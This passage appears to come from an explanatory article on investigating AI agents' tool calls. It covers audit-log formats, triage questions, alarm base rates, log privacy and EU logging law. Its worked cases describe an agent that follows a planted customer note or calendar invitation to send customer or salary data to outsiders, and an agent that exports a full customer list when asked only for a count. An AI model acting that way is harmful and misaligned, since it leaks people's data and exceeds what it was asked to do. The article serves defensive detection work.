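| Where data came from | Sources, with hashes | Trust labels | Links between steps | Reference to the preceding event |
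| Agent version | Hashes of the code | Model and version | No field | Optional evidence of the software running |

All four formats cover the tool, the authority behind the call and its result. Their designers disagree most about the user's request. With only a hash of the request, an analyst can confirm that a message from the host is the original, but can't recover a message that the host has deleted. Without the request, an analyst would struggle to tell the export the user requested from the one that overreached.

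Only Bindschaedler and colleagues store the proposed call and the executed call separately, which would show if a program between the model and the CRM had replaced the upload address. Kühlewind and Birkholz instead have the user's software, the agent and the service each record their own part, so a false entry by one may contradict another's record.

None of the formats has a field for the owner of the destination, the device behind the session or the user's usual behaviour, so a company could fill in every field of any format and still lack the evidence most likely to expose the impostor. There is also little evidence about which format works best for analysts. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten security benchmarks for agents and found that none assessed the completeness of an audit log.

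### An order of questions

An analyst should begin with whatever could stop further harm, then move to the cheap questions that clear most legitimate calls.

| Question | What a rule can settle | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is data still leaving, and how sensitive is it? | The number of records, the fields, other calls to the same address | Whether to suspend the agent |
| 2. Who owns the address? | Whether it is on the list of suppliers | Finding the owner if it isn't |
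| 3. Did the user ask for this? | Whether a plan written from the request includes the tool | Vague requests and changes of mind |
| 4. Where did the address come from? | A text search through the conversation, the tool results and the agent's memory files | Whether a suspicious note is an attack or an honest mistake |
| 5. Was it really the user? | Whether the device, network and hour match the user's usual ones | A phone call |
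| 6. Was the company allowed to send this data? | Whether there is a current contract | Whether the contract covers balances |

The analyst can usually leave the last question until morning, but shouldn't skip it just because the export turns out to be genuine. The baseline helps earlier, in choosing which calls to examine, so it isn't on the list.

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant proposes looking up the salary and then sending an email. A rule blocks both calls because the task covered only reading the calendar and because untrusted text had prompted them, so nobody has to decide whether the invitation looks malicious.

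The rule must run somewhere with access to these facts. A gateway in front of the mail service would receive only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it would have to either refuse all outside mail or let this message through.

For calls that do need a person, Surapani and colleagues object to prompts that ask only "allow this action?", because the reviewer can't tell what authority an approval would give. They want the prompt to show the operation, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the call, and to offer a few definite choices, such as approving the call once, narrowing it or confirming a refusal. They would reserve fresh approval for consequential actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. An upload to an outside address belongs in the same group. They admit that nobody knows the right number of prompts. People approve everything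 mechanically when there are too many, but if there are too few, reviewers may be asked only after the data has gone.

### The completed export call

In the first three cases below, the manager typed the request at 5 p.m. and the host queued the work to run that night. All four exports contained the contact details and balances of 2,400 customers.

| Field | Requested | Injected | Overreach | Impostor |
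|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Export all EU customers and send the list to the mailing firm" | "Summarise the notes on our EU customers" | "How many EU customers do we have?" | "Export all EU customers and send the list to the mailing firm", followed by an address |
| Typed at | 17:00, usual laptop | 17:00, usual laptop | 17:00, usual laptop | 02:12, unfamiliar device |
| Source of the address | List of suppliers | A customer note | An earlier task | The conversation |
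| Owner of the address | The mailing firm | Unknown | A supplier with a contract for other work | Unknown account at a file-sharing service |
| Earlier calls | One supplier lookup | 60 customer notes | A search that stopped at 100 results | Searches for large balances and for tools that send files |
| Check against the request | Allowed | Blocked as unknown | Blocked as unknown | Allowed |
| Verdict | Genuine request, too much data | Prompt injection | Agent exceeded its task | Stolen session |

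The check against the request ran the next morning, so "blocked" means that it would have stopped the call.

In the requested case, the team can close the security alert, but the mailing firm has received balances it didn't need. The company should ask the firm to delete them, and should change crm_export to leave balances out by default. If the team had stopped once it found the manager's request, the firm would receive balances again at the next mailing.

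For the injected export, the team blocks the address and removes the planted note, keeping a copy. Its search for other affected agents should include their memory files. A stranger now has the customer data, so the company must also handle a data breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives a company 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the authorities.

The excessive export went to a supplier the company knows, which makes recovery easier. The company can ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted the file. It should also replace the agent's crm_export tool with one that returns only counts, and find out why the agent could still use an old address.

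If the evidence points to an impostor, the team should first end the session and revoke every token issued from it. It should then phone the manager on a known number, since an intruder may be reading the manager's messages. The team should also review the rest of the session.

### A case that stays undecided

Suppose the manager had written "Please sort out the spring mailing", and the host had kept the conversation but not the text of the notes the agent read. The upload address isn't on the supplier list, and somebody registered it anonymously three weeks ago. The request came from the manager's usual laptop at the usual time. The manager thinks the mailing firm may have changed its address, but the firm is closed until Monday.

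An impostor is now unlikely, but the other three explanations remain possible. The manager may have wanted this export, and the firm may really have moved. A planted note may have supplied a false address. The agent may have sent the full list when the manager wanted only a draft letter.

The verdict should be "undecided", but the team still has to act. It should block the address, suspend exports and treat the file as possibly stolen, because a mailing three days late does much less harm than a second leak. On Monday, someone should call the firm on the number in the contract. If the firm confirms the address, the list went to the right company, though it may still be unclear whether the manager wanted it sent. If the firm has never heard of the address, the team knows the list went to the wrong recipient but can't show how the agent got the address, because the text of the notes is gone.

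### Why most alarms are false

No team can ask these questions about every call. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, and 10 of them are malicious. Shavit's check against the user's request caught 76% of malicious calls in hijacked sessions, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones.

At those rates, the check catches 7.6 of the 10 malicious calls on average. It also flags 5% of the other 99,990 calls, or about 5,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 660 is real. Reading the day's alarms at a minute each would take 83 hours.

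The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the problem:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of an attack given an alarm. For this company, the result is

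0.0001 × 0.76 / (0.0001 × 0.76 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0015

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A check that caught all 10 attacks at the same false positive rate would raise it only from 0.15% to 0.20%.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records and suffered two break-ins a day, with each break-in affecting ten records. Even with a detector that caught every break-in, the false alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. If the detector caught only 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would still be real.

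For half of this company's alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag only about one legitimate call in 13,000. Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for its coding reviewer, which is far below 5% but would still produce 400 false alarms a day here.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if half of all alarms were false, and thought even this was optimistic. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system at that rate. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection at the time.

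### Combining evidence

The calculation improves quickly when an alarm requires several independent signs of trouble. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in malicious calls than in legitimate ones. For the check above, the ratio is 0.76 / 0.05 = 15.2. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

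Suppose that 90% of malicious calls and 2% of legitimate calls send data outside the company. Of the calls that send data outside, suppose that 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the legitimate ones use an address that isn't on the supplier list. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones.

| Calls that meet every condition so far | Malicious | Legitimate | Share malicious |
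|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the check against the request | 7.6 | 5,000 | 0.15% |
| Data sent outside the company | 6.8 | 100 | 6.4% |
| Address not on the list of suppliers | 6.2 | 5 | 55% |

The team now has about 11 alarms a day, and more than half are real, but it misses almost four of the 10 malicious calls instead of two or three. It can miss fewer by using the evidence to rank the alarms, with the export call near the top, and reading as far down the list as it has time for.

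The signs also have to be independent among legitimate calls, but they often aren't. A check that exempts lookups mostly flags calls that change or send something, so a flagged legitimate call is more likely than an average one to send data outside. If 20% of the falsely flagged calls sent data outside instead of 2%, the last row would contain 50 legitimate calls, and only 11% of the alarms would be real. A company should therefore measure each new sign on the calls that its earlier checks flagged.

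A second reviewer with much the same information as the first helps less than the supplier list. Shavit's guardian released about a quarter of the legitimate calls it reviewed. At that rate, 5,000 false alarms would fall to about 3,750. The supplier list is cruder, but it adds a fact that the check against the request lacked.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the same problem as a choice of when to respond. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that wait for a time before responding. Waiting is sensible for a slightly odd search, since later calls may explain it, but not for an upload, because the file will be gone by the time the team responds.

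### What the log itself costs

Storage is the smallest problem. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, 100,000 daily calls take up about 51 megabytes a day, or 19 gigabytes a year. Conversations and tool results take more space, but their contents are the bigger problem. A complete log might hold customers' balances, the manager's messages and details of access tokens, which makes it a good target for thieves.

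A company can protect this material in several ways:

- Redaction removes sensitive values before storage. It is the safest method, but nobody can recover the values if an investigation needs them.
- Hashing lets an analyst confirm a value without storing it. It protects long texts better than short ones, because an attacker can hash every plausible balance and look for a match.
- Encryption keeps the text readable for people with the key.

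Chen and colleagues recommend hashing the arguments, but their example stores the hash next to the plain text, which defeats the purpose.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The company derives the event keys from a shared key for the group of events, and anyone who obtains the shared key, for instance through a court order, can read the entire group. Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the sensitive content apart from the hash chain, the linked hashes that reveal later changes. The chain contains only the hash of a conversation, so a company can delete an old conversation without breaking the chain.

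Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even just a hash with an outside log reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. They suggest encrypting the identifiers that link records so that only the auditor can read them, or using a different identifier for each service when nobody needs to link the records.

They leave retention periods to later guidance, and Surapani and colleagues find that privacy law doesn't specify how much of a delegation chain a company must keep. A company could reasonably delete conversations and tool results after 30 days, keep the structured records for a year, and suspend deletion whenever an investigation starts. This would have preserved the note in the undecided case. An intruder who exported one country's customers each week could continue after the first conversations had been deleted, but the structured records would still contain the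 number of customers in each export.

Employees have reason to worry about such a log. It shows when the manager works, from which device and roughly where, and it contains every question the manager typed, perhaps including a request for help with a sick note. A baseline turns these records into a profile of the manager. The company should tell its staff what it records, let only a few people open the conversations, and log each time they do. It should also keep the log out of performance reviews, or employees will move their questions to tools the company can't monitor. Rules on monitoring staff differ by country, and in some countries the company must consult employee representatives first.

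### Logging duties in EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace what the systems did. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets a minimum of six months, both for providers and for organisations that use high-risk systems. Surapani and colleagues note that writers on agent security often cite Article 13 for record-keeping, although that article is about transparency.

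These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Most sales agents will probably never be subject to them. The Act's high-risk fields include employment, education and essential services, but it exempts systems in those fields that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work without materially influencing a decision. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a company that used its agents' logs to profile employees and judge their work should check whether the monitoring tool is high-risk, even if the sales agent isn't.

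The Act requires results such as traceability and human oversight but doesn't prescribe a log format. None of the four formats is required, and adopting one doesn't prove compliance.

The GDPR already applies to the export call, whether or not the agent counts as high-risk. The company needs a lawful basis for sending the balances and for keeping the log. The manager and the 2,400 customers can also ask what data the company holds about them, and the answer must cover the logs.
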